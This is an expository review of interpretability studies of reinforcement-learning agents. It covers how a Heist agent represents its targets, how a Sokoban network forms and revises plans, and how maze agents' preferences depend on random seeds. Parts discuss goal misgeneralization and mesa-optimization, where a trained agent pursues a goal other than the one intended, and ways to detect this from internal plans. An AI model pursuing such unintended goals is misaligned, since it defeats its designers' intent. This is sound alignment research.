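Trim nevertheless used the melt-fill idea to offer another explanation for why real cheese attracted the mouse more reliably than the edits did. Mini and colleagues might have found every representation of the cheese but edited it too late. If the network has already discarded a dead end for lack of cheese by this layer, adding a cheese signal there cannot restore the route. Researchers could test this by inserting activations from a maze with cheese in the dead end, once at an early layer and once at the layer with channel 55, replacing only the activations at the cheese's position each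 time. If Trim is right, the early edit should send the mouse into the dead end much more often than the later one.

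## An agent that collects keys in order: several goals in shared channels

In the maze game, cheese is the only thing to collect, so a channel that marks the cheese doesn't have to distinguish it from other targets. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, studied an agent with up to four things to collect. The agent plays Heist, another Procgen game, in which a gem lies behind up to three locks. Each lock opens only with the key of its own colour, and the agent needs the keys in a fixed order: blue, green, red. Wall and background colours vary between levels, according to *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023).

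The Cape Town researchers reused Hilton and colleagues' small CoinRun network design and trained the network with PPO for about 800 million steps. A network this small failed to learn the game from the usual 200 to 500 levels, but with unlimited levels it earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. The network has no memory, so its only information about which keys the agent has collected comes from the current picture.

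### One maze, four objects

The researchers built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the foot of the T and an object at the end of one arm. At each step of a run, they drew the maze four times, with a different object in the same place each time (a blue key, a green key, a red key or a gem), and ran the network on all four images. The walls and the agent's position were identical, so any difference in the activations came from the object. For each channel, they averaged the activations over the grid.

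The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, although the researchers had expected different channels to respond to different objects. As the agent moved, a channel's average activation changed in nearly the same way whatever the object was. The correlation between these changes averaged 0.956 in a layer called conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer.

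A constant difference between two series does not affect their correlation. Suppose a channel's averages at four steps are −2.0, −1.8, −1.5 and −1.1 with the blue key in place, and −1.4, −1.2, −0.9 and −0.5 with the green key. The second series is 0.6 higher throughout, but the correlation is exactly 1.

The researchers concluded that the network encodes the target in how active a channel is, not in which channel is active. The constant gaps show that the channels respond to the object. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the maze and the moves were the same in all four series, so even a channel that did not respond to the object would have a correlation of 1.

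Averaging over the grid also hides where the difference arises. Suppose a channel has 64 activations, and the one at the key is 6.4 higher for a green key than for a blue one. The channel's average is then 0.1 higher at every step, as long as the key stays where it is. An ordinary key detector that responds more strongly to some colours would therefore produce the same parallel time courses.

The first layer, conv1a, does contain specialised channels. Five of them identified blue keys, five red keys and three the gem, all with more than 90 per cent accuracy. So the network starts with fairly specific detectors and mixes their signals later. The contrast with the cheese-tracking channels may also be smaller than it looks, because the mouse's mazes contained no other object those channels could have responded to.

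### Blue first, even without locks

For the next experiment, the researchers built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. They shuffled the objects between trials. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs.

In training, a blue key always came with a blue lock that blocked the way, so fetching the key and doing whatever brought the gem closer led to the same moves. In the cross maze, these two goals call for different moves, and the agent mostly fetched the key. Langosco and colleagues' agent similarly collected keys it had no use for.

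The researchers then tried to change the agent's choice with a very simple edit. They added one number c to every activation a in a layer:

a′ = a + c.

The steering vectors for the mouse changed each activation by a different amount, and those amounts depended on where the cheese or the open path was. A uniform offset contains no information about any object or place, yet it redirected the agent:

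| Layer edited | Offset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key first in 93% of runs |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem in 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value tried | Gem in 50% |

The agent usually still reached an object, but at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. The results are the best from a sweep over many values, so they may be somewhat better than is typical. The researchers also say it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object. Even the required sign can differ between layers, since the red key required a negative offset in conv4a and a positive one in conv2a.

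Offsets in the first layer worked best for the gem. The researchers suggest that such an early edit bypasses the learned order of targets, because the network has not yet combined its information about them. But adding a constant to the first layer is a little like tinting the picture. If the tint made the keys unrecognisable, the agent would go for the gem as it does in levels without keys. Checking whether later layers still detected the keys after the edit would help distinguish these explanations.

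### Do negative activations mark places to visit?

The researchers tracked the channel averages through complete episodes to explain the offsets. The averages rose sharply whenever the agent collected something. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of one episode to −0.8 near the end. Values were strongly negative along the corridors the agent still had to visit, and those around each object went to nearly zero once the agent had collected it. The researchers call this *spatial gating*.

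On this account, a positive offset makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. That fits the result at +4.8 but does not explain why a negative offset in conv4a sends the agent to the red key, which it normally collects last of the three. The researchers suggest there may be a wraparound effect but say they are unsure.

Another result counts against the explanation. The researchers had tried steering vectors that pointed towards or away from a particular object, as Mini and colleagues had done with cheese, and found them far less effective than the uniform offset. If the offset worked by imitating a later stage of the game, a vector for the blue key should have worked at least as well, because it should imitate the key's disappearance much more closely than adding 4.8 everywhere does.

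The researchers tested the gating idea by *clamping*, or holding activations at a fixed value while the agent plays. In the cross maze, they clamped the conv4a activations for three of the four arms to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. It still avoided the clamped arms when they shuffled the objects. They removed channels from the edit one at a time and found a set of 13 of the layer's 32 channels that was enough for a 100 per cent success rate. Leaving out one of these channels lowered the rate by up to 25 per cent.

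This is good evidence that the layer stores what attracts the agent at each location, but weaker evidence that negative values mark it. This is because clamping a region to zero erases whatever the 13 channels carry there, including any sign of an object. An agent that can detect an object in only one arm will presumably go to that arm. Subtracting the cheese vector had much the same effect on the mouse.

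The researchers also describe gating in two ways that imply opposite results. Erasing negative activations should keep the agent away if they mark places worth visiting, but attract it if they suppress future targets until their turn comes. The agent stayed away, which supports the first description.

If the network replaces negative values with zero straight after this layer, −12.6 and −0.8 have the same effect on later layers, and clamping a region to zero can affect the agent only by removing positive activations. Clamping only the negative activations, and then only the positive ones, would show which of them affect the agent.

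### Linear probes by layer

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the agent's current target and the direction in which it should move. The layers called fc1 to fc3 are the fully connected ones that follow the convolutions:

| Accuracy (%) for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
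| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

They interpret this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a direction. Accuracy for the target does fall after conv4a, but accuracy for direction hardly supports a separate second stage. It is only 3.7 percentage points higher in fc2 than in conv3a, and it dips in between.

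The lowest figures probably reflect the limits of the probes more than those of the network. Single channels in conv1a can identify blue keys with over 90 per cent accuracy, so a probe with access to the whole layer should do better than chance by using those channels alone. The researchers describe fc3 as the stage where the network produces its action probabilities, so that layer must contain information about direction.

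The high figures also need careful interpretation, because the keys still in the picture determine the target. If there is a blue key, it is the target, and if not, the green one is next. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting the keys, even if the network never computes anything like a current target. The cross maze is a better test, because there the agent sometimes takes another key while the blue one is still present.

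### Why a sparse autoencoder might separate the objects

A channel that responds to several objects may be a sign of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own mixture of channels. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these mixtures. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection, and then rebuilds the original activations from them. If x is the list of activations at one position, then

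f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where f lists the strengths of the features, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ makes the features sparser.

Suppose a blue key produces the activations (1, 0) in two channels, a green key (0, 1) and a red key (0.71, 0.71). Each channel responds to two of the keys. An autoencoder with only blue and green features could reconstruct the red key's activations by using both features at a strength of 0.71, with a sparsity penalty of 1.42λ. Adding a third feature for the red key reduces the penalty to λ. The penalty therefore favors a separate feature for each key.

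Now suppose the keys produce (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). These all lie in the same direction, so one feature at three different strengths can reconstruct them perfectly, and the penalty doesn't favor separating them. The Cape Town researchers reasoned that if the network encodes objects by strength, a sparse autoencoder should find shared features again, but if the channels hide mixtures of separate features, it should separate them.

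They trained five autoencoders on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as channels. When the reconstructions replaced the layer's activations, the agent achieved 99.6 per cent of its original performance for conv4a and 102 per cent for conv3a. To test whether each feature was specific to one object, they placed all four objects at the ends of a forked maze, clamped one feature at one position, and recorded where the agent went. Like individual channels, individual features could attract the agent to several objects, depending on the value they were clamped to.

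This fits the idea that the objects share channels but does not strongly confirm it, because nearly perfect reconstruction is easy with this many features. An autoencoder for 32 channels could use 64 of its 128 features to copy the channels, one for the positive part of each and one for the negative part, and rebuild every activation without separating the objects. Only the sparsity penalty discourages this, so the test depends on how sparse the features were, which reconstruction scores do not measure.

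Most of the successful edits also used values far above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so recording which objects activate each feature in the unedited network would be more informative.

### Sparse autoencoders on other policies

Researchers working on other policies have found more specific features, though the evidence varies in quality. In the closest parallel, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), researchers trained autoencoders on an agent's 32 activations per square. They found interpretable features, but they had chosen which autoencoders to keep by visual inspection.

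Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, studied a network that solves the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. They trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, using the length of the route as a penalty. Some of the network's features were active on points at the outer edge, others on points in dense clusters, and others on points on one side of a dividing line. The researchers labelled the features by looking at plots. They made no edits, and describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

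In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie examined a deep Q-network that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man from the game's score. One feature was active when the player moved left along the bottom of the screen, and another when the player was losing the last life. The second surprised DuPlessie, since no action can help at that point. But Q-learning trains a network to predict future reward, and recognising that the game is over makes the prediction more accurate.

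About 80 per cent of DuPlessie's 2,048 features never fired in 1,000 games. Each input activates 50 features, so the remaining 410 or so fire on about 12 per cent of inputs on average. By DuPlessie's rule of thumb, features that fire on more than 10 per cent of inputs are unlikely to be interpretable. The two examples fire on only 1 to 2.4 per cent, so they may not be typical.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how specific the features are. Their agent sorts shapes into four buckets by a hidden rule, which it must infer from whether the game accepts its moves. They trained it first to imitate successful moves and then with A2C. Whenever the agent chose a bucket, at least one of the features they had selected for that bucket was active. However, when any of a bucket's features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51 per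 cent of the time on average. They also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's actions, so it is less surprising that it found features for them.

The most thorough tests are on robot policies. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) studied policies that learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward. They named each feature by a fixed rule and kept the name only if it still fitted on new episodes. In one policy, OpenVLA, clamping a feature made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92 per cent of steps for 12 of 14 kinds of motion, compared with at most 25 per cent before clamping. Random directions of the same size had little effect, and an untrained copy of the network yielded no features that could be named.

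Even there, a feature's correct name did not always predict the effect of editing it. In another robot policy, π₀.₅, clamping the feature for movement in one direction reduced such movement from 36 to 6 per cent of steps. An earlier study of such policies found that most features respond only to a few memorised episodes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this finding to the study's averaging of activations over the whole input. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that a policy's features will separate cleanly.

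### Edits outside the normal range

The Heist offsets raise a problem for any study that edits activations. If an edit produces activations that never occur in the game, the network may respond through a route it never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this a *hidden pathway* and give a small example. One unit in their network computes

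ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit's output is 0 for all of them. Subtracting the average of B from the average of A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output is now 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network then classifies the input as A, as the researcher intended, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates. (For the second B input, the vector works through a unit that A inputs do use.)

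Resampling can cause the same problem, although it uses only values the network has computed. Suppose the natural activations of two channels fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders, shifted activations away from the natural ones. Such shifts can be harmless, for example if the next layer's weights cancel them, so a shift alone does not invalidate a result.

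In Heist, adding 4.8 everywhere changes the activations at walls and empty corridors as well as at keys. If the network replaces negative activations with zero after the layer, the offset would also make many normally zero activations positive, much as in the example. The Cape Town researchers accept that the offset may not work through the network's usual way of choosing a target. They consider clamping more reliable because zero is within the normal range. Zero is normal for each activation separately, but a whole arm in which 13 channels are exactly zero may never occur in the game.

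One remedy is to keep edits on the curved surface where the network's natural activations lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares such edits with the usual straight-line ones. In Heist, this would mean moving the activations along the path they take as the agent collects its keys. If the agent then switched from blue to green to red, the case for gating would be much stronger.

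Most of the Heist results also come from a single saved copy of the network. The gating pattern appeared in copies from other points in training, but the roles of individual channels drifted, so the set of 13 channels is probably specific to that copy. It is also unclear whether other agents are as easy to redirect. In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, researchers studied a transformer with 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They had little success retargeting the agent by using probes to look for its intermediate goals, but retraining small subsets of its weights did change which rewards it pursued.

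## A Sokoban player: reading and changing a plan

A probe could identify the Heist agent's next target just by detecting which keys were left in the picture. But the picture doesn't show the route an agent will take over its next thirty moves. If a simple probe can read that route from a network's activations, the network must have already done most of the computation needed to find it. Researchers have tested this on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

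### The puzzle and the agent

The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there. The player earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and earns another 10 for finishing the level. Each move also loses the player 0.01 or 0.1 points, depending on the study.

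Programs that plan usually contain a model of the game, which gives the result of any move, and a search procedure that tries sequences of moves in the model. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built an agent without either. They trained it on 900,000 levels with an actor-critic method. Its network has three convolutional layers with memory. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. Every layer keeps 32 activations for each square of the grid and passes them to the next tick, so a computation can continue after the agent has started moving. After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 per cent of new levels.

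### What would count as planning

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. An agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think. To test the last effect, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, and it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. But extra time would help any computation that needs several rounds to reach an answer, whether or not it involves a plan.

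Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning that concern the network's internals. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. An experiment could contradict each condition. Probes might find no plan, a faulty plan might never improve, or editing the plan might leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

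*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, by researchers at FAR.AI, distinguishes having a plan from *search*, which means generating several plans, evaluating the predicted outcome of each and choosing the best. An agent could have a plan and follow it without searching.

The agent may instead have learned local rules, such as "push a box towards a target if nothing is in the way". An agent following such rules would choose its next move from the current board and would not need to represent later moves.

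### A level worked by hand

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan as a map. For every square, they asked which way the agent will be moving when it next enters the square, and which way it will push the next box that leaves the square. The answer to each question is up, down, left, right or never.

Here is an invented level with two boxes, where A is the agent, B a box and T a target. In the two maps, a dot means "never".

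```
the level            box pushes           agent's moves

# # # # # # # #      # # # # # # # #      # # # # # # # #
# . . # # # # #      # . . # # # # #      # ↑ → # # # # #
# A B T . B T #      # . ↓ . . → . #      # ← ↓ → → → . #
# . . # # # # #      # . ↑ # # # # #      # ↓ ↑ # # # # #
# . . # # # # #      # . . # # # # #      # ↓ → # # # # #
# # # # # # # #      # # # # # # # #      # # # # # # # #
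```

Moving right first pushes the left-hand box onto a target and earns a point, but the box then blocks the corridor, so the agent can never get the other box onto its target. Pushing the left-hand box up instead would leave it stuck in a corner.

The solution takes 17 moves. The agent goes up, right and down, which pushes the left-hand box out of the way. It then goes right three times, and the third move pushes the other box onto its target. It walks back four squares to the left, then goes down twice, right once and up once, which returns the left-hand box to its original square. Finally it goes left, up and right, and the last move pushes this box onto the target at the entrance. Each move subtracts 0.01 points, so the total is 12 − 0.17 = 11.83 points. The tempting first move leads to a total of about −0.2, since the agent gets one point and then wanders until the level ends after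 about 120 steps.

The maps show only the next use of each square. The left-hand box leaves its starting square twice, first downwards and later to the right, so the arrow there points down until the first push and to the right afterwards. If the agent were about to make the tempting mistake, the arrow would point to the right from the beginning.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained an agent of Guez's design for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. They trained each linear probe on one layer's activations, either at a single square or in the 3 × 3 block around it. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on the picture itself.

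The agent never uses most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. For each of the five answers, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. The macro score averages the five results, so always answering "never" would score only about 0.2. Averaging their figures for the separate answers gives:

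| Prediction | Probe's input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's moves | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's moves | 3 × 3 block | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 3 × 3 block | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

One square of the picture contains almost no information about where a box will go, so the network has added it. Using a larger block of squares improves the scores from the network only a little, which suggests that the network stores most of the information about a square at that square.

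The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of its next ten moves. Linear probes on a whole layer predicted these moves only slightly better than probes on the picture. The network therefore seems to store the plan as a map rather than a list, although a linear probe could miss a list stored in some other form.

In the FAR.AI study, a probe for box pushes predicted at least 90 per cent of them 50 steps before they happened. A high score alone could reflect a simple local rule, such as that a box entering a corridor will probably keep going. But accuracy this far ahead is much harder to explain by a rule about a box's immediate surroundings.

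### How the plan changes before the agent moves

Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. During these ticks, the probes' scores rose in all three layers. In the illustrated levels, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Sometimes the routes from two boxes at first headed for the same target, and a few ticks later one of the boxes had a route to a different target.

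They also built levels much like the one above, with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares (the text once gives the second length as 4). To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps respectively. In the examples with the longest corridor, the agent first planned to push the nearest box straight into the entrance, while its planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When this path reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the box aside. The agent needed more steps when the path had farther to grow, as we would expect if the path's arrival causes the change.

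The agent sometimes gains planning time on its own. The FAR.AI team noticed that it would walk in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, the F1 score for box pushes was 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at similar times in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start of an episode removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the team trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, standing still replaced many of the circles. Most circles therefore seem to give the agent time to plan, though some may be accidental.

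### Editing the plan

A probe has one list of weights for each answer, and Bush and colleagues used these lists as steering vectors. To mark a square as "never", for example, they added the weights for "never" to the 32 activations at that square.

They tried this on 200 levels where the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and on another 200 where it could push one box along a short or a long route. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and put an arrow on the first square of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way, which it would not normally do. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

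| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors changed the agent's path surprisingly often, and their success rate varied by more than 30 percentage points from one set to another. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short path can divert the agent. The edits to the agent's path also worked much less well without the "never" marks, so they partly resemble putting up a wall. The box edits in the third layer are better evidence, because random vectors hardly ever had the same effect.

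In the published examples, the edit changed the network's planned route as well as its next move. The researchers had put an arrow on only one square of the long route, but a few steps later the probes found arrows along the rest of it.

Another 200 levels had a box next to the entrance of a corridor, as in the worked example. The agent solved most of them when given extra time, but none without it. When the researchers edited the second layer to mark the entrance as a square that the agent would enter, it solved many of them without extra time. This edit imitates the moment when the path from the far end reaches the entrance. Edits can therefore improve the agent's play as well as divert it.

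All these levels were handmade. The FAR.AI team tested single moves in ordinary hard levels, where an edited arrow changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The failures were mostly pushes that would have trapped the box. When the team counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. For arrows that marked the agent's own moves, the figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. The agent's behaviour therefore seems to depend mainly on its plan for the boxes. Bush and colleagues reached a similar view because most errors in the decoded plans concerned the agent's walks between pushes.

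### Channels that already contain the map

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), several members of the FAR.AI team later inspected all 96 channels in the three layers of the earlier study's network. Many channels were already maps of future moves, so they did not need probes. In one channel, for instance, a high activation at a square means that a box there will go right.

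They call these *path channels* and counted 59: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine directions. Of the other 37, eight encode the next move, eight mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. This lets the network store two different pushes from the same square. In the worked example, a short-term channel could hold the left-hand box's downward push while a long-term channel holds its later push to the right. After the first push, the second can move into a short-term channel.

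To test whether the network relies on these channels to store its plan, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels alone does not explain this difference, because erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

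The researchers also edited the channels directly to see whether they could make the agent take a different move that they had chosen. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, only slightly better than the 82.5 per cent for the earlier probe. The improvement was much larger for the agent's channels, from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent. Edits to the channels that carry the next move worked almost every time, as expected, because those channels are so close to the output.

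### How a path grows

Because the plan is visible in single channels, the researchers could study how the weights between them build it. The picture first activates path channels next to boxes and targets. Filters that the researchers call *plan extension kernels* then lengthen these fragments. In simplified form, the two filters for the "right" channel are:

```
forwards         backwards

0  0  0          0  0  0
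1  0  0          0  0  1
0  0  0          0  0  0
```

The first gives each square the value of its left-hand neighbour, and the second gives it the value of its right-hand neighbour. Suppose a corridor has a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. If the network keeps the old values and applies both filters, the path grows like this:

```
square         1  2  3  4  5  6

at first       1  0  0  0  1  0
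one round      1  1  0  1  1  0
two rounds     1  1  1  1  1  0
```

Growing from both ends connects the box to the target in two rounds, while growing from the box alone would take four. Other filters pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the path turn a corner. These filters are weaker, so paths continue straight where they can. Signals from walls and targets subtract activation, which stops the path from running through them.

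Trim and Grayston suspected that the maze network used this kind of flood fill, but they had only pictures of its activations. In the Sokoban network, researchers can identify the weights responsible and test them.

When two routes compete for the same box, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other. Suppose "down" has an activation of 0.6 at the box and "right" has 0.5, and in each round the stronger one gains the difference and the weaker one loses it. The activations become 0.7 and 0.4 after one round, and 1.0 and 0.1 after two. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this suppression in the real network on a level with two equally good routes. The slightly stronger route soon eliminated the other, but when they set the weights between the two channels to zero, both stayed active.

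The network handles dead ends in a similar way. A path that runs into a wall gets a negative activation there, which the extension kernels carry back along the path until the path fades and another can replace it. From 512 levels, the researchers collected cases where part of a path had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels often come from competition between directions rather than from dead ends.

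This account also explained why the network, with its output stage modified to accept larger grids, could solve simple zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15 squares. The activations faded along the path. Multiplying the weights that maintain the path by 1.2 extended the limit to 25 × 25. A larger factor could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks that they had trained separately. They have not explained some of the network's behavior, including what determines when it switches from one box to another.

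### A plan built by local rules

The weights show that the two rival explanations are less opposed than they seemed. Each filter is a local rule that combines only a square and its neighbours, but the rules act on a map of future pushes, and repeating them produces routes across the whole grid. The experiments rule out a set of rules that chooses the next move directly from the current picture. Such rules would not explain why the network stores a route well in advance, or why editing the route changes what the agent does later.

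The evidence is therefore strong that the network forms plans and that these plans influence its behaviour, which are two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions. The evidence for the third, that the network evaluates its plans, is weaker. Bush and colleagues rely on examples in which a planned route changes after running into a problem. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to avoid it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. The network also drew routes from boxes to targets in levels with no agent to push the boxes. This suggests that it connects boxes to targets without fully checking whether the agent could carry out the plan.

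The backtracking experiment is better evidence that the network evaluates plans, because it shows how an obstacle can eliminate a route. But rejecting an impossible route doesn't require comparing the outcomes of several possible ones. In the earlier study, the FAR.AI team looked for a signal that measured how good each plan was and found none. The benefit of extra thinking time was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The team concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the strict sense.

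In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went further and called the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They regard the strength of a path's activation as a kind of value estimate, because it determines which route the network chooses. But one of their experiments shows how rough this estimate is. They gave the network two partly drawn routes of 13 and 7 squares, each with two squares missing, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, and nothing in the path channels measures their length. "Optimizer" is a reasonable description of what this process usually achieves, but it is misleading if it suggests that the network compares routes by length.

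The Sokoban evidence is nevertheless unusually strong. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) studied an agent that searches for food in a large world and sees only its surroundings. They could decode its position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its memory, which they take as a sign of planning. However, an agent that moves in regular patterns would also be predictable, and decoding alone cannot show that the agent uses this information. The researchers note that behaviour hardly distinguishes planning from a simple heuristic, and suggest that planning may not be a yes-or-no matter. For Sokoban, at least, asking which of the conditions the network meets is more informative than asking whether it "really" plans.

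### What the plan reveals about the goal

The plan specifies where each box should go, often long before the box gets there. It also makes the targets' role clearer than the cheese's role in the maze network, where a cheese-tracking channel could be active even when the mouse went to the corner. In Sokoban, paths grow backwards from the targets and the agent follows them, so the network treats the targets as destinations and not just as objects to detect.

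But the plan does not show which property the agent uses to identify a destination, so it leaves the same ambiguity that Langosco and colleagues found in their mice. For example, if every target in training had a blue tile beside it, an agent that pushed boxes to the square next to a blue tile would plan the same routes as one that recognised targets.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by training a Sokoban agent this way and then moving the tiles away from the targets. If the backward paths now started next to the tiles, researchers would see the wrong goal in the plan before the agent pushed any boxes. This would be an advantage over watching the agent play, since one push can ruin a level. The studies described here did not run this test.

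A readable plan can also fail to show what the agent prefers. The training reward penalizes the agent for every step, but the path channels reflect this penalty only indirectly, in how soon a route connects. Someone who read the finished plan might conclude that the agent had compared route lengths, and would then mispredict its choice between the two partly drawn routes. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, could switch the network to a different plan for no apparent reason.

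## Hundreds of maze agents: predicting preferences from training history

Most of the studies described so far examined one network or a handful. If the same training with a different random seed would have produced a different goal, then studying one network reveals little about the training method. Training an agent in a small maze takes little compute, so researchers can train hundreds and test whether the goal depends on the seed.

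### A yellow line, a hundred times over

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the mouse that learned to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They found that the original test by Langosco and colleagues was flawed because the game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the network receives it. This erased the line in about half the levels and the gem in about a fifth. The mouse may have passed over many red lines because it could not see them.

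Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it reached that object first in 80 per cent of levels.

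Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line and others chose the gem, and most still navigated competently. Whether an agent seemed to favour colour or shape depended only on its random seed.

The likely reason is the way a computer stores colour. The picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. Against a black background, the objects appear as follows:

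| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

In training, an agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and the reward is the same. An agent that relies on the green grid will later go to the yellow gem instead of the red line because it cannot detect the red line. If the line is green, this agent can detect both objects, and they are equally bright. When it chooses the line, it must be responding to the line's shape or size. The apparent preference for colour over shape may therefore arise partly because the agent cannot detect one of the objects.

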